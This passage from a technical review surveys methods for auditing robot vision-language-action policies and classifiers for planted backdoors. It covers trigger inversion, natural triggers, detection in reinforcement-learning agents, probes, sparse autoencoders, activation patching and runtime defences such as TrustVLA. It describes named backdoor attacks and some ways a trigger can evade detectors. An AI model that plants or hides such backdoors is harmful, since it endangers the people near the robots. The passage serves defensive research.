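The same search, applied to clean $V$ images and the same images with the trigger added, gives a second list, $M_2$, which describes what the trigger contributes. The trigger counts as natural if the two lists overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

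Here $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose four features separate the classes, the trigger uses five, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the lists share three features, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2, so the trigger is natural. If they share only one, it looks planted. Two lists can also differ by chance, because the search is partly random and uses few clean images. EX-RAY therefore also accepts a trigger as natural if each list can replace the other on more than 80% of the images.

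Copying in both directions matters because a trigger can turn a $V$ into a $T$ by adding features of $T$ or by suppressing features of $V$. In one clean model, a one-way comparison produced two lists that shared only one entry, although the trigger was natural. The two-way lists overlapped much more.

Liu, Shen and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS, and the table shows their results. The triggers were polygons stuck on the signs or photo filters applied to the whole image.

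| TrojAI round and trigger | Backdoored models caught, ABS → with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS → with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
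| Round 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |

Across tests that included a smaller one on ImageNet models, EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms, but it also discarded 0 to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had caught. In round 2, a polygon alarm from ABS alone multiplied the odds of a backdoor by about 2.3, because ABS flagged 92% of the backdoored models but also 39% of the clean ones. Adding EX-RAY raised the factor to about 21. An auditor who needs to justify an accusation needs that stronger evidence, while one who is only listing things to test on the real robot might prefer to accept more false alarms and miss fewer backdoors.

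Neural Cleanse did much worse on the same round. It caught 180 of 252 backdoored models but also flagged 332 of 552 clean ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a backdoor. EX-RAY cut the false alarms to 73, but also cut the correct detections to 127.

The comparison also helped with triggers made of natural features, which are closer to those used on robots. One attack teaches a classifier to label a picture "bird" when it contains both a car and an aeroplane. When ABS was allowed to look for large triggers, it flagged all five backdoored models and all twenty clean ones. EX-RAY cleared sixteen of the clean models and none of the backdoored ones. In another of these tests, the natural trigger that ABS found for "deer" resembled antlers, the same link that Khaddaj and colleagues cite.

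EX-RAY can miss a planted trigger that resembles a legitimate difference between two classes. In one backdoored model, the classes were two signs, one with a red border and the other with a white one. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. An attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose. EX-RAY can also flag a natural trigger as planted when two classes are so similar that almost any small change to the image turns one into the other, and the change resembles neither.

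### How common natural triggers are

The TrojAI models were synthetic, and their similar-looking signs may have made natural triggers unusually common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 ordinary models, published online, that classify images, text and other data. They used 20 known attacks as a guide to what to look for and found 315 natural triggers, at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

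Some natural triggers were stronger than an attacker would need. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to the same wrong class. By comparison, a planted trigger that Tao and colleagues show covers 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews. The obvious explanation is that a standard set of film reviews comes from the website Rotten Tomatoes, although Tao and colleagues don't trace the cause. They attribute natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's design and the training procedure.

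Finding a small, reliable trigger is therefore poor evidence that someone planted it. Robot demonstrations are narrower than ImageNet, so we have little reason to expect fewer natural triggers in robot policies.

### Inversion for agents that act

Researchers have adapted trigger inversion to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a reward. Most of this work uses games. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied contests between two simulated ants or humanoids, such as a race to opposite finish lines. A backdoored humanoid plays normally until its opponent makes a certain sequence of movements, and then falls over.

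There are no labels to search through here, so Guo, Li and colleagues use the suspect agent's reward. They train a new opponent whose reward is the opposite of the suspect's. It acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, or 40 against an ant, and then stands still for 50 more while the method totals how badly the suspect performs. The wait is necessary because a triggered agent stumbles for a while before it falls, and detection improved as the wait grew to 50 steps.

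They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each combination of body and game. A single search often found no trigger, and in the hardest case it succeeded from only 11.6% of random starting conditions. Repeating the search from many starting conditions separated all the backdoored agents from the clean ones. No clean agent had a natural trigger. This is encouraging after the results for classifiers, but the tests counted only drastic failures, and the agents acted on an empty plain with a single opponent. A robot in a kitchen could learn the wrong response to many more things.

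*BIRD* takes its clue from how the attacker trains the agent. Many reinforcement-learning agents come with a value network, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its present situation. An attacker who plants a backdoor by paying the agent for the bad action also teaches the value network that the trigger promises a high reward. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, therefore search for the change to the agent's observations that the value network rates most highly. They add it to the real game and compare the true scores:

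$$\phi = \frac{\text{average score with the change} - \text{average score without it}}{\text{largest possible difference in score}}$$

A clean agent should do as well or better with a change that its own value network rates highly, while a backdoored agent should do far worse. The method flags an agent if $\phi$ is $-0.9$ or lower. In the arcade game Qbert, for example, the backdoored agents averaged about 13,500 points without their trigger and 150 with it.

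Chen, Guo and colleagues ran nine such tests, each with five backdoored and five clean agents. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that makes no mistakes. BIRD scored 0.909 on Qbert, meaning it caught every backdoored agent and wrongly flagged one clean one. It scored 1.0 in a team combat game and 0.667 in a contest where one humanoid tries to block another. Judging the same recovered triggers by their size scored 0.571, 0.347 and 0.263 in these three tests, even with a carefully tuned threshold. They also ran Neural Cleanse itself, which relies on the size rule, treating each possible action as a label. It could be used only in the six tests where agents choose from a short list of actions, and it did poorly in all of them.

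The newest of these methods, *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), only needs to watch the agent play in a simulator. It searches a tree whose branches are sequences of actions by the opponent. It tries a branch, measures how much the agent's score drops, and spends more of its later attempts near the branches that lowered it most. The table shows the percentage of 500 random starts from which each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three columns come from a simulated mobile phone network whose controller reacted to its trigger nearly always, sometimes or rarely.

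| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Network, nearly always | Network, sometimes | Network, rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 58.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5 | 60.9 | 94.9 | 48.4 | 12.1 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |

For the ant, random movements did about as well as PolicyCleanse, so a good detection figure can mean only that the backdoor was easy to set off. The humanoid and the phone network are better tests, and the tree search is clearly ahead on all but the most responsive network. The tree search found no triggers in clean agents, but Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers.

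Claims about accuracy in this field need some caution. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that the SHINE method reconstructs triggers more faithfully than BIRD, except when the trigger is a sequence of moves. Chen, Chin and colleagues ran SHINE's published code on Atari games and wrote to its first author several times, but could not reproduce the published results.

TrojAI also held rounds on reinforcement-learning agents. According to Reese and colleagues, a technique that works for one kind of AI often fails for another, and the teams had to do significant work each time the domain changed, even when the general idea stayed the same.

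### Why the recipe breaks for a VLA

No published study appears to have used optimisation to reconstruct a physical trigger from a VLA. The VLA defences of 2026 use other methods. *TrustVLA* (2026) looks for a compact suspicious region in each camera image while the robot runs, and *When Attention Betrays* (2026) looks for image features that deviate from a clean reference set.

The closest work concerns the models that VLAs are built from. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes an inversion method for CLIP and SigLIP, two networks that learn to match images with text. Against one text-based attack on CLIP, the method flagged 92% of the backdoored models, and 87% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. It took about six minutes per model. SigLIP, which both OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ use to process images, was harder, possibly because it spreads its internal representations more widely. A clean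 result for the image network would not rule out a backdoor in the robot's policy, because an attacker can plant one later, when the whole policy learns from demonstrations.

Neural Cleanse needs a target label, and a robot's backdoor often has none. *TMT* (2026) points out that a triggered VLA need not produce the same output in every situation or at every moment. An arm that is supposed to carry the toxic box to the right has to move left first if the box is on its left, so no single action can serve as $y_t$. A few attacks do have one fixed target command. *DropVLA* makes the gripper open, and an auditor could search for an image change that produces this command while the arm is carrying something. But even if the auditor searched for triggers for every gripper and arm command, the outlier rule would still lack a set of comparable labels, because some commands are naturally much easier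 to provoke than others.

A single action may also look harmless, as in *FlowHijack*'s slow drift. A search that follows the harm to its end has to alternate between running the policy and the simulator dozens of times. Ordinary optimisation calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the result, but most simulators don't supply that calculation for contact between a gripper and a tin. Waiting as PolicyCleanse does would not be enough either. Its 50 steps correspond to one chunk from $\pi_0$, or about a second of movement, in which the arm would hardly have reached the soup.

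The penalty on size causes a different problem, because it steers the search away from large triggers such as a red mug. The mug also changes in appearance, growing as the wrist camera approaches, turning as the arm moves and disappearing behind the gripper. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observe in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods assume a static pattern in the image, and so miss triggers such as a change of photographic style. A search for the smallest pattern that makes a VLA fail would be more likely to return a few odd pixels than a mug. Those pixels might exploit a natural weakness that no object in the kitchen could set off.

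Some triggers are not in the image. Zhang, Obidov and Yang use ground contact as a trigger, and they also list attacks in which the robot's previous commands set off the backdoor. A trigger in the arm's starting pose should be easier to search for than one in an image, because the pose is only a handful of joint angles. But even the clean $\pi_0$ rarely copes with a changed starting pose, so a search for poses that cause failure would succeed almost everywhere, and the result would not be evidence of a backdoor.

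### Searching over objects in a simulator

An auditor could search over scenes instead of pixels, varying the factors in the response table: which object is present, its state and position, the arm's starting pose and the instruction. Plan2Cleanse is the closest tested precedent, because it works with sequences of events and needs no access to the policy's weights. Its tests did not include a VLA, so what follows is a proposal.

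The search needs a score to maximise, and task failure is a bad choice. It would lead straight to moved cameras and crowded tables, which defeat clean policies too. A better score compares the suspect with a policy trained on trusted data:

$$S(z) = D_{\text{suspect}}(z) - D_{\text{clean}}(z)$$

Here $z$ is a change to the scene, and $D$ is the share of rollouts in which a policy breaks the response table in a particular way, such as by taking an object nobody asked for. If a new starting pose makes the suspect policy fail in 95% of rollouts and the clean policy in 93%, the pose scores 0.02. If the suspect moves a toxic box in 97% of rollouts and the clean policy never does, the box scores 0.97 and the search should concentrate there.

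A guided search beats random trials only if a near miss scores better than a complete miss. Zhou and colleagues' packaged cookies give mixed evidence on this. A search that began with a wrapper of random noise would have been heading towards the original wrapper, but one that tried steadily longer packets would usually have shown no progress until it reached the right one. Counting an arm that reaches for the box but fails to lift it as a partial success would give the search more information, especially with a clumsy policy like OpenVLA.

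The number of possible scenes also grows quickly. With 500 objects, four states, ten positions and five instructions, there are 100,000 scenes, even before objects are combined. A search of 1,000 rollouts, the limit in the Plan2Cleanse tests, would cover at most 1% of them. The search can also only choose from objects that someone has modelled. It makes sense to use the search for the large space of states, positions and combinations, and to test the kitchen's actual products one by one in paired rollouts.

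### What a recovered trigger proves

If a recovered trigger works repeatedly on new scenes, the policy is sensitive to it. This matters whether or not someone planted the trigger, because anyone who discovers a natural trigger can exploit it just as well as a planted one. The auditor should confirm the trigger with a real object in front of the real robot, since a pattern of pixels may stop working when printed and placed on a table.

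The form of a reconstructed trigger, like that of any other trigger, doesn't show who put the sensitivity there. Liu, Shen and colleagues found one possible clue in how models respond to repair. They retrained five backdoored and five clean classifiers to ignore the triggers found in them, with the same effort for each. Afterwards, the smallest working trigger had grown from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored models but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, so planted triggers were apparently easier to remove. This evidence comes from only ten small classifiers, with no similar test on robots, and is too weak to support an accusation.

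An auditor can still use a recovered trigger to search the training data, as long as the search isn't limited to the trigger's exact appearance. In all six models that Wang, Yao and colleagues examined, the recovered trigger and the original activated the same neurons, even where they looked quite different. Demonstrations that activate those neurons are therefore better candidates for inspection than ones that contain a similar-looking patch.

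EX-RAY's comparison of two classes might be adapted to robots by comparing two legitimate tasks, although no study has tested this. Suppose a policy's proper tasks include fetching soup and fetching a red mug, but when told to fetch the soup, it reaches for the mug whenever one is on the table. The auditor would find the smallest set of internal features that, when copied from one run to the other, changes the soup-fetching movement into the mug-fetching movement, and the reverse. The auditor would then find a second set using pairs of scenes with and without the mug, all under the soup instruction. If the two sets largely overlap, the mug is probably setting off the ordinary mug-fetching behaviour at the wrong time, as one would expect from unbalanced demonstrations. If they have little in common, the response needs another explanation.

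One difficulty is that the two tasks differ in their instruction while the paired scenes differ in their image, so the sets may differ near the input even for a policy with no planted trigger. The comparison would have to use a layer where the policy has combined instruction and image. The auditor would also have to compare movements at the same stage of the task and decide how close two movements must be to count as the same. For the toxic box, there may be no legitimate task to compare with.

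Agreement between the sets would not rule out a backdoor either. *FlipVLA* reports that in an unmodified OpenVLA-OFT, a few channels in the early layers are enough to tell whether a given object is in view, for all three objects tested. This compact representation suggests that the comparison is practical. But the same observation led to the study's attack, which builds its backdoor from features that the clean policy already has.

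## Locating the cause of a response inside the policy

When a red mug changes what a robot arm does, some computation inside the policy must link the mug in the camera image to the motor commands. An auditor with the policy's weights can try to trace that computation.

A VLA cuts each camera image into square patches (256 in OpenVLA) and turns every patch and every piece of the instruction into a token, a list of up to a few thousand numbers. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a second step, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations, and the policy computes its actions from the final activations.

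Researchers study a policy's activations with attention maps, probes, learned feature dictionaries and interventions, listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The first three describe what is happening inside the policy. In an intervention, researchers change activations and observe the result, so they can test what causes the behaviour.

### Attention maps

In an attention step, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and the weights add up to 1. Averaging the weights each image patch receives gives a map of which parts of the image the policy draws on most.

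*When Attention Betrays* compares these maps with and without a trigger in view. In the backdoored policies it examined, the shallow layers attended to much the same regions either way, but the deep layers shifted their attention from the task's objects to the trigger. The study's defence, Bera, uses this shift in three steps.

Bera first learns what ordinary image tokens look like. It takes about a fifth of the policy's successful runs and computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of their final-layer tokens. Each token $b$ in a new image then gets the score

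$$s = (b-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b-\mu)$$

which is large if the token is unusual even after allowing for normal variation. Next, in each layer from the middle of the network onwards, Bera sorts the patches into six groups by the attention they receive and keeps the group that receives most. Patches that are both unusual and strongly attended are suspects. Finally, Bera blanks them out, and a separate network trained to fill gaps in pictures redraws them. The policy acts on the redrawn image.

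The tests used real robots with backdoors that made them, for example, hit a teddy bear or the table when a checkerboard covered 10% of the view. Over four tasks with 30 trials each, Bera cut the attack success rate on OpenVLA from 90–97% to 3–7%, and lowered the task success rate without the trigger by at most about 3 percentage points. Preventing the attack did not always mean the robot completed the intended task. With DexGraspVLA, another VLA, the robot did what the user wanted in 74% of triggered trials after the repair, compared with 34% for the best competing method.

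Attention contributed less to these results than the study's title suggests. On a scale that averages clean success with the share of attacks prevented, the full Bera method scored 87.5, compared with 78.8 without the attention step and 57.5 without the test for unusual tokens. Bera also did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which suited the scene. The method seems to work mainly by finding things that look out of place.

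A person's hand above a worktop can also look out of place. Bera hardly affected the handshaking task, one of the four tasks, presumably because hands appeared often in that task's reference runs. The study did not test an object that was missing from the reference runs but should have changed the robot's behaviour.

### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To find out whether a layer registers the red mug, the auditor collects activations $h$ from scenes with and without it, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that

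$$P(\text{mug in view}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + c)}}$$

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. If the probe also works on new scenes, the layer contains the information. This is weak evidence of a trigger, because any policy that can fetch a mug has to register that one is there.

A policy can also encode information but make little use of it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on the late layers of five VLAs, and the probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But the robots' behaviour often depended very little on the instruction. When told not to do a task, $\pi_{0.5}$ did it in 29 of 30 runs.

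In language models, a probe can also miss a signal that the model uses. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger for research. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French. The researchers used ordinary sentences to train a probe at each layer to tell French from English. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the activations at the end of the text in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been there.

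They suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the ordinary difference between French and English. They could not confirm this, because that difference has no stable direction in most of these layers. But the probes missed a signal that was driving the behaviour. Similarly, a probe trained on ordinary runs of fetching a mug might show nothing unusual while a trigger was already steering the arm towards a mug.

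### Learned feature dictionaries

A probe can find only what the auditor has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each entry $d_i$ is a feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 features for OpenVLA, with about 64 features active for any one token. An auditor can look at the scenes that activate a feature and guess what it represents.

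*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single feature responds only to the trigger and whether switching it off removes the backdoor. The tests used two Gaperon models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each of which has one trigger for French and another for German. The paper compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with random text from the training mixture, so that a feature for French in general would not be mistaken for a trigger detector.

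They then set a feature to zero on a triggered prompt (ablation) to see whether the language switch disappeared, and added the feature on an ordinary prompt (steering) to see whether the switch appeared.

Midway through the larger model, features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream identified the triggers perfectly or almost perfectly. Those in the attention and MLP outputs had almost no effect on behaviour. For example, one dictionary for the attention output had a perfect detector of the French trigger, but steering with its features produced French in at most 1% of ordinary prompts, and ablating them changed nothing. Ablating features in the residual stream cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3% and triggered German from 92% to 0%. Steering with residual-stream features produced French in 89% of ordinary prompts but almost never produced German.

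A feature can therefore reliably indicate that a trigger is present without helping to cause the policy's response. An auditor can use such a feature to detect the trigger but should not expect deleting it to remove the backdoor.

Auditors usually don't know the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text that never contained it. These dictionaries included features that steered ordinary prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's approximation, triggered switches fell to 16% for French and zero for German, before they ablated anything. The dictionaries captured the model's ability to change language but lost the trigger's signal. An auditor of a robot could similarly find the features for grasping a mug, which every useful policy needs, and miss the trigger that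 activates them.

Robot policies contain features that people can interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features for basic movements, for meanings and for particular memorised episodes. Training on small datasets increased memorisation. Poisoned demonstrations are usually a small and repetitive set, so a planted response might show up among the memorised features, but the harmless habits of any policy trained on a few demonstrations might show up there too.

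A dictionary can also distort the policy it describes. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the dictionary's approximations, its success rate fell from 68% to almost zero in three of the four layers they tried and to 35% in the other, even though the approximations were at least 91% accurate by the usual statistical measure. OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong step, and in failed runs the arm usually stopped moving. $\pi_{0.5}$, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded about 96% of the time. An auditor should run this replacement test before interpreting a policy's features.

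### Interventions on a robot's activations

Jin and colleagues then tested which features affect the robot's behavior. They looked for features whose activity changed at key moments of a task, such as grasping or releasing an object, and set them to zero one at a time. In OpenVLA, zeroing each of the five top-ranked features lowered success by 19 percentage points on average. Zeroing features chosen because they were highly active lowered it by about 4 points, and zeroing randomly chosen features had no effect.

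The results differed for $\pi_{0.5}$, which consists of a vision-language model and a second network, the action expert, that generates the movements. Zeroing a single feature in the vision-language part lowered success by less than 3 points on average. In the action expert, zeroing one of the selected features lowered success by 81 to 96 points, and in one layer even zeroing random features lowered it by 23 points. If almost any change makes the robot fail, an auditor learns little about the removed feature from a failure. An auditor therefore needs a control, such as a random change of the same size.

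Activation patching is more specific, because it carries a state over from one run to another. The auditor runs the policy on a scene with the mug and stores the activations. They then run it on the same scene without the mug, but replace the activations at one place with the stored ones. If $D$ measures how far the planned movement heads towards the place where the mug stood, the result is

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}} \times 100\%$$

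Suppose the gripper next moves 6 cm towards that spot with the mug in view and 0 cm without it. If patching one layer produces a 4.5 cm movement, the patch recovers 75% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues used patching to trace the French trigger through the model. Many attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) in layers 3 to 7 combine the Latin words, and none contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into French. Corrupting this path removed the trigger's effect but also harmed the model's ordinary abilities.

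Grant and colleagues patched activations throughout whole robot rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the movements of the recorded task 99.6% of the time and completed the requested task in only 2.6% of runs. The effect was weaker in two other VLAs, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, which followed the recorded task 52% and 57% of the time, respectively.

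The researchers repeated the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm, using two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. With activations from the block task inserted, an arm told to move the toy stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. With activations from the toy task inserted, an arm told to stack the blocks moved the toy in 18 of 26. The arm never did the wrong task when its activations were left unchanged, and did it once in 48 trials when they were changed randomly by the same amount. They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials the arm reached for the old position and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there.

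The inserted activations came from late layers and evidently encoded movement to a location rather than a target object. An auditor who patches only these layers may learn how the arm reached the toxic box but not why the policy selected it. Grant and colleagues found that the vision-language part of a policy mainly selects the goal and the action expert mainly produces the movement. A trigger that changes the robot's goal should therefore be easier to trace in the vision-language part, starting from the image patches that show the object.

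Other work has steered robot policies towards chosen behaviours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies internal directions for properties such as speed and uses them to change the movements of $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA, including on a real arm. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses features that researchers choose in advance.

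These robot studies show that internal features can cause a robot's movements, but none of them examined a planted trigger. Work on the Gaperon models shows how a few words can control a language model's output. No published study appears to have used patching or feature ablation to trace a planted physical trigger through a VLA to the action it causes.

### TrustVLA's masking test

*TrustVLA* comes closest. It intervenes on the camera image rather than the activations, and it uses the activations to decide whether the intervention worked.

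Its first part is an uncertainty score. The last step of a language model normally gives each of $V$ possible next tokens a score. TrustVLA applies this step to every token at every layer, exponentiates the scores and adds them up to get a total $E$, which it treats as evidence. The uncertainty at that place is

$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

so it is 0.5 when there is no evidence and falls to 0.1 when $E = 8V$. These values are diagnostic readings, not real probabilities.

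When a trigger was in view, uncertainty in the backdoored policies' late layers became nearly uniform across the image, whereas in clean runs it varied. Uncertainty in the first layer became more uneven than usual. TrustVLA combines three measurements into one score, $R$: how far the uncertainty has collapsed, how much evidence has built up, and how uneven the first layer is. It scales each measurement against clean runs and raises an alarm if $R$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is also set from clean runs alone.

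After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for a small region of the image that could be responsible. It finds the patches that receive much more attention in the deep layers than on average across all layers, and builds compact candidate regions around them. A region can cover at most 16 of the 256 patches, or about 6% of the image. TrustVLA then masks each candidate region $S$ in turn and recalculates the score. A region passes if

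$$R(\text{image with } S \text{ masked}) \le \tau$$

that is, if hiding it brings the score back to normal. Among the regions that pass, TrustVLA prefers one that lowers the score a lot while covering little of the image. It then fills that region in from its surroundings, which is called inpainting, and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region passes, it reports a threat and does not attempt a repair.

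The masking test improves on attention alone. On triggered BadVLA runs, the robot completed its task 74% of the time when TrustVLA chose the region by attention only, and 88% of the time with the full method.

The main experiments covered BadVLA and INFUSE, an attack whose backdoor survives later training on clean data. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs and all 2,000 triggered INFUSE runs, and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. The table shows how well the robot then did its task, with ranges across the four LIBERO suites.

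| Backdoored policy | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger | With the trigger and TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, BadVLA | 94.0–98.6% | 0% | 84.0–97.6% |
| OpenVLA, INFUSE | 92.6–98.0% | 0% | 86.6–97.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, BadVLA | 79.8–96.0% | 0–0.6% | 60.6–90.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm, strawberries into a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm, stacking blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

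Recovery was weaker on the real arm, where the trigger was a purple wooden block, partly because the backdoor had already damaged the policy. The policy moved the strawberries successfully in 26 of 30 runs before the poisoning, but afterward TrustVLA had little more than 17 successes to restore.

*TrustVLA* calls a region that passes the masking test a "compact causal footprint". The test shows that the region causes the high score, but the recovered task success is better evidence of whether the region also causes the robot's behaviour.

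### The controls TrustVLA lacks

An auditor also needs to know how TrustVLA responds to harmless objects. The study tested this only with two plain patches, a white one in the top left corner of the image and a grey one in the centre, each covering 10% of the image. The robot attempted one LIBERO task 20 times with each patch. It succeeded every time, and TrustVLA raised no alarms.

With 20 runs and no alarm, the true false alarm rate for a given patch could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. But the kind of object matters more than the number of runs. A plain patch gives the robot no reason to act differently, so the test shows only that TrustVLA can avoid a false alarm when the policy's behavior doesn't change. Testing whether it mistakes a proper response for an attack would require something the robot should respond to, such as a glass in the arm's path or a hand near the gripper.

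The 4,000 clean runs don't fill this gap, because they are standard LIBERO tasks of the kind that TrustVLA used to set its thresholds. (Other researchers have since tested it on unfamiliar tasks, which the next section covers.)

*TrustVLA* also does not claim to repair "semantic triggers inseparable from task objects", and says that the system should stop safely in such cases. If a red mug is the trigger and the user has asked for that mug, painting it out of the image stops the attack but also removes the object the robot needs for the task.

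### Legitimate causes are also strong and compact

Suppose a robot arm stops when it sees a striped marker on the bench, as the operator's rule requires. The marker takes up only a few patches of the image. The policy's deep layers should attend to it strongly, because the robot's next action depends on it. A probe should detect the marker, and masking it or ablating the right features should make the arm carry on. The evidence would look much the same if an attacker had planted the response.

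A hand near the gripper or a stop sign should produce evidence similar to that of a planted trigger. If an auditor found no strong internal cause for the arm's reaction to a hand, the policy might not be reacting to people at all, which would be worrying. A strong, compact cause shows which object the policy is responding to, but the auditor still needs the response table to judge whether it should respond to that object.

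The study did not measure whether a proper stop would push TrustVLA's score above its threshold. That probably depends on the clean runs used to set the threshold. If those runs include people and markers, they may score as normal. If not, a hand could look as abnormal as a trigger.

A false alarm could then be dangerous, because the next step is to erase the object. A hand or a glass at the far side of a worktop can easily fit into 16 patches. Once the method has painted out the hand, the policy's input shows an empty bench, with nothing to make the robot slow down. The repair would look successful by the study's own measures, because the score returns to normal and the robot finishes its task. LIBERO's scoring ignores collisions, so it would not reveal the problem either.

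A separate safety controller would still protect the person, but it might not protect a glass or stop the arm from touching a hot pan. Bera has the same risk because it also redraws the parts of the image it flags as suspicious.

Auditors can avoid this risk by masking regions only in recorded images, as with BYOVLA's blurring step, so no robot acts on the altered images.

### Comparing the paths of related responses

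Internal evidence might still help separate the two cases if the auditor compares several objects. A policy that properly slows down for a bare hand should also slow down for a gloved one. The auditor can find the features through which the bare hand causes the slowing, then ablate them in scenes with each hand. If the slowing disappears in both scenes, the policy handles both hands the same way. The auditor could also check whether the slowing passes through the internal directions for speed that researchers have already found.

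For the toxic box, one could compare the features behind the robot's response with those behind its responses to drain cleaner and rat poison. If the features behind its response to the box play no part in its handling of other poisons, the robot is probably not responding to the danger. This comparison could help show whether two similar-looking responses have the same cause, which paired scenes cannot show. No one appears to have tried this comparison on a backdoored robot.

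Results from language models suggest that such comparisons need care. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three Gaperon models and compared the ten attention heads most important for carrying planted triggers with the ten most important for normally setting the output language. Three to six heads appeared in both lists, giving a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

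The planted triggers thus worked through much of the same machinery that the models normally use to write French or German. A planted trigger that sends an arm towards a mug would probably also use the policy's ordinary grasping machinery. Overlap near the output therefore does not show that a response is legitimate. This is a problem for any rule that counts overlap as evidence against a planted trigger, as EX-RAY does for image classifiers.

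It may be more useful to compare the early layers, where the policy recognises the object. In Gaperon-8B, probes distinguished the trigger from ordinary French through many of the middle layers, and the two looked alike only at the very end. But a separate early path would not prove an attack, because the operator's striped marker also had its own set of demonstrations and probably has such a path too. The *FlipVLA* attack shows that a shared path would not rule out an attack either.

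In the larger Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues found features that responded to both the French and the German trigger, in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. The smaller model had none. If large robot policies behave the same way, an auditor who has confirmed one planted trigger could look for others by searching recorded scenes for anything else that activates the same features. The search might also turn up legitimate planted responses, such as the one to the striped marker.

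## Monitoring for triggers during unfamiliar tasks

An auditor can test a policy on 500 kitchen objects, but the robot will keep encountering new ones, and users will ask for tasks that nobody tested. *OGAM* (2026), which describes a failure monitor for VLAs, calls exhaustive testing impossible because there are too many combinations of requests, including infeasible and hazardous ones. A runtime monitor checks each rollout while the robot is working and raises an alarm if something looks wrong, so it might catch a trigger that the audit missed.

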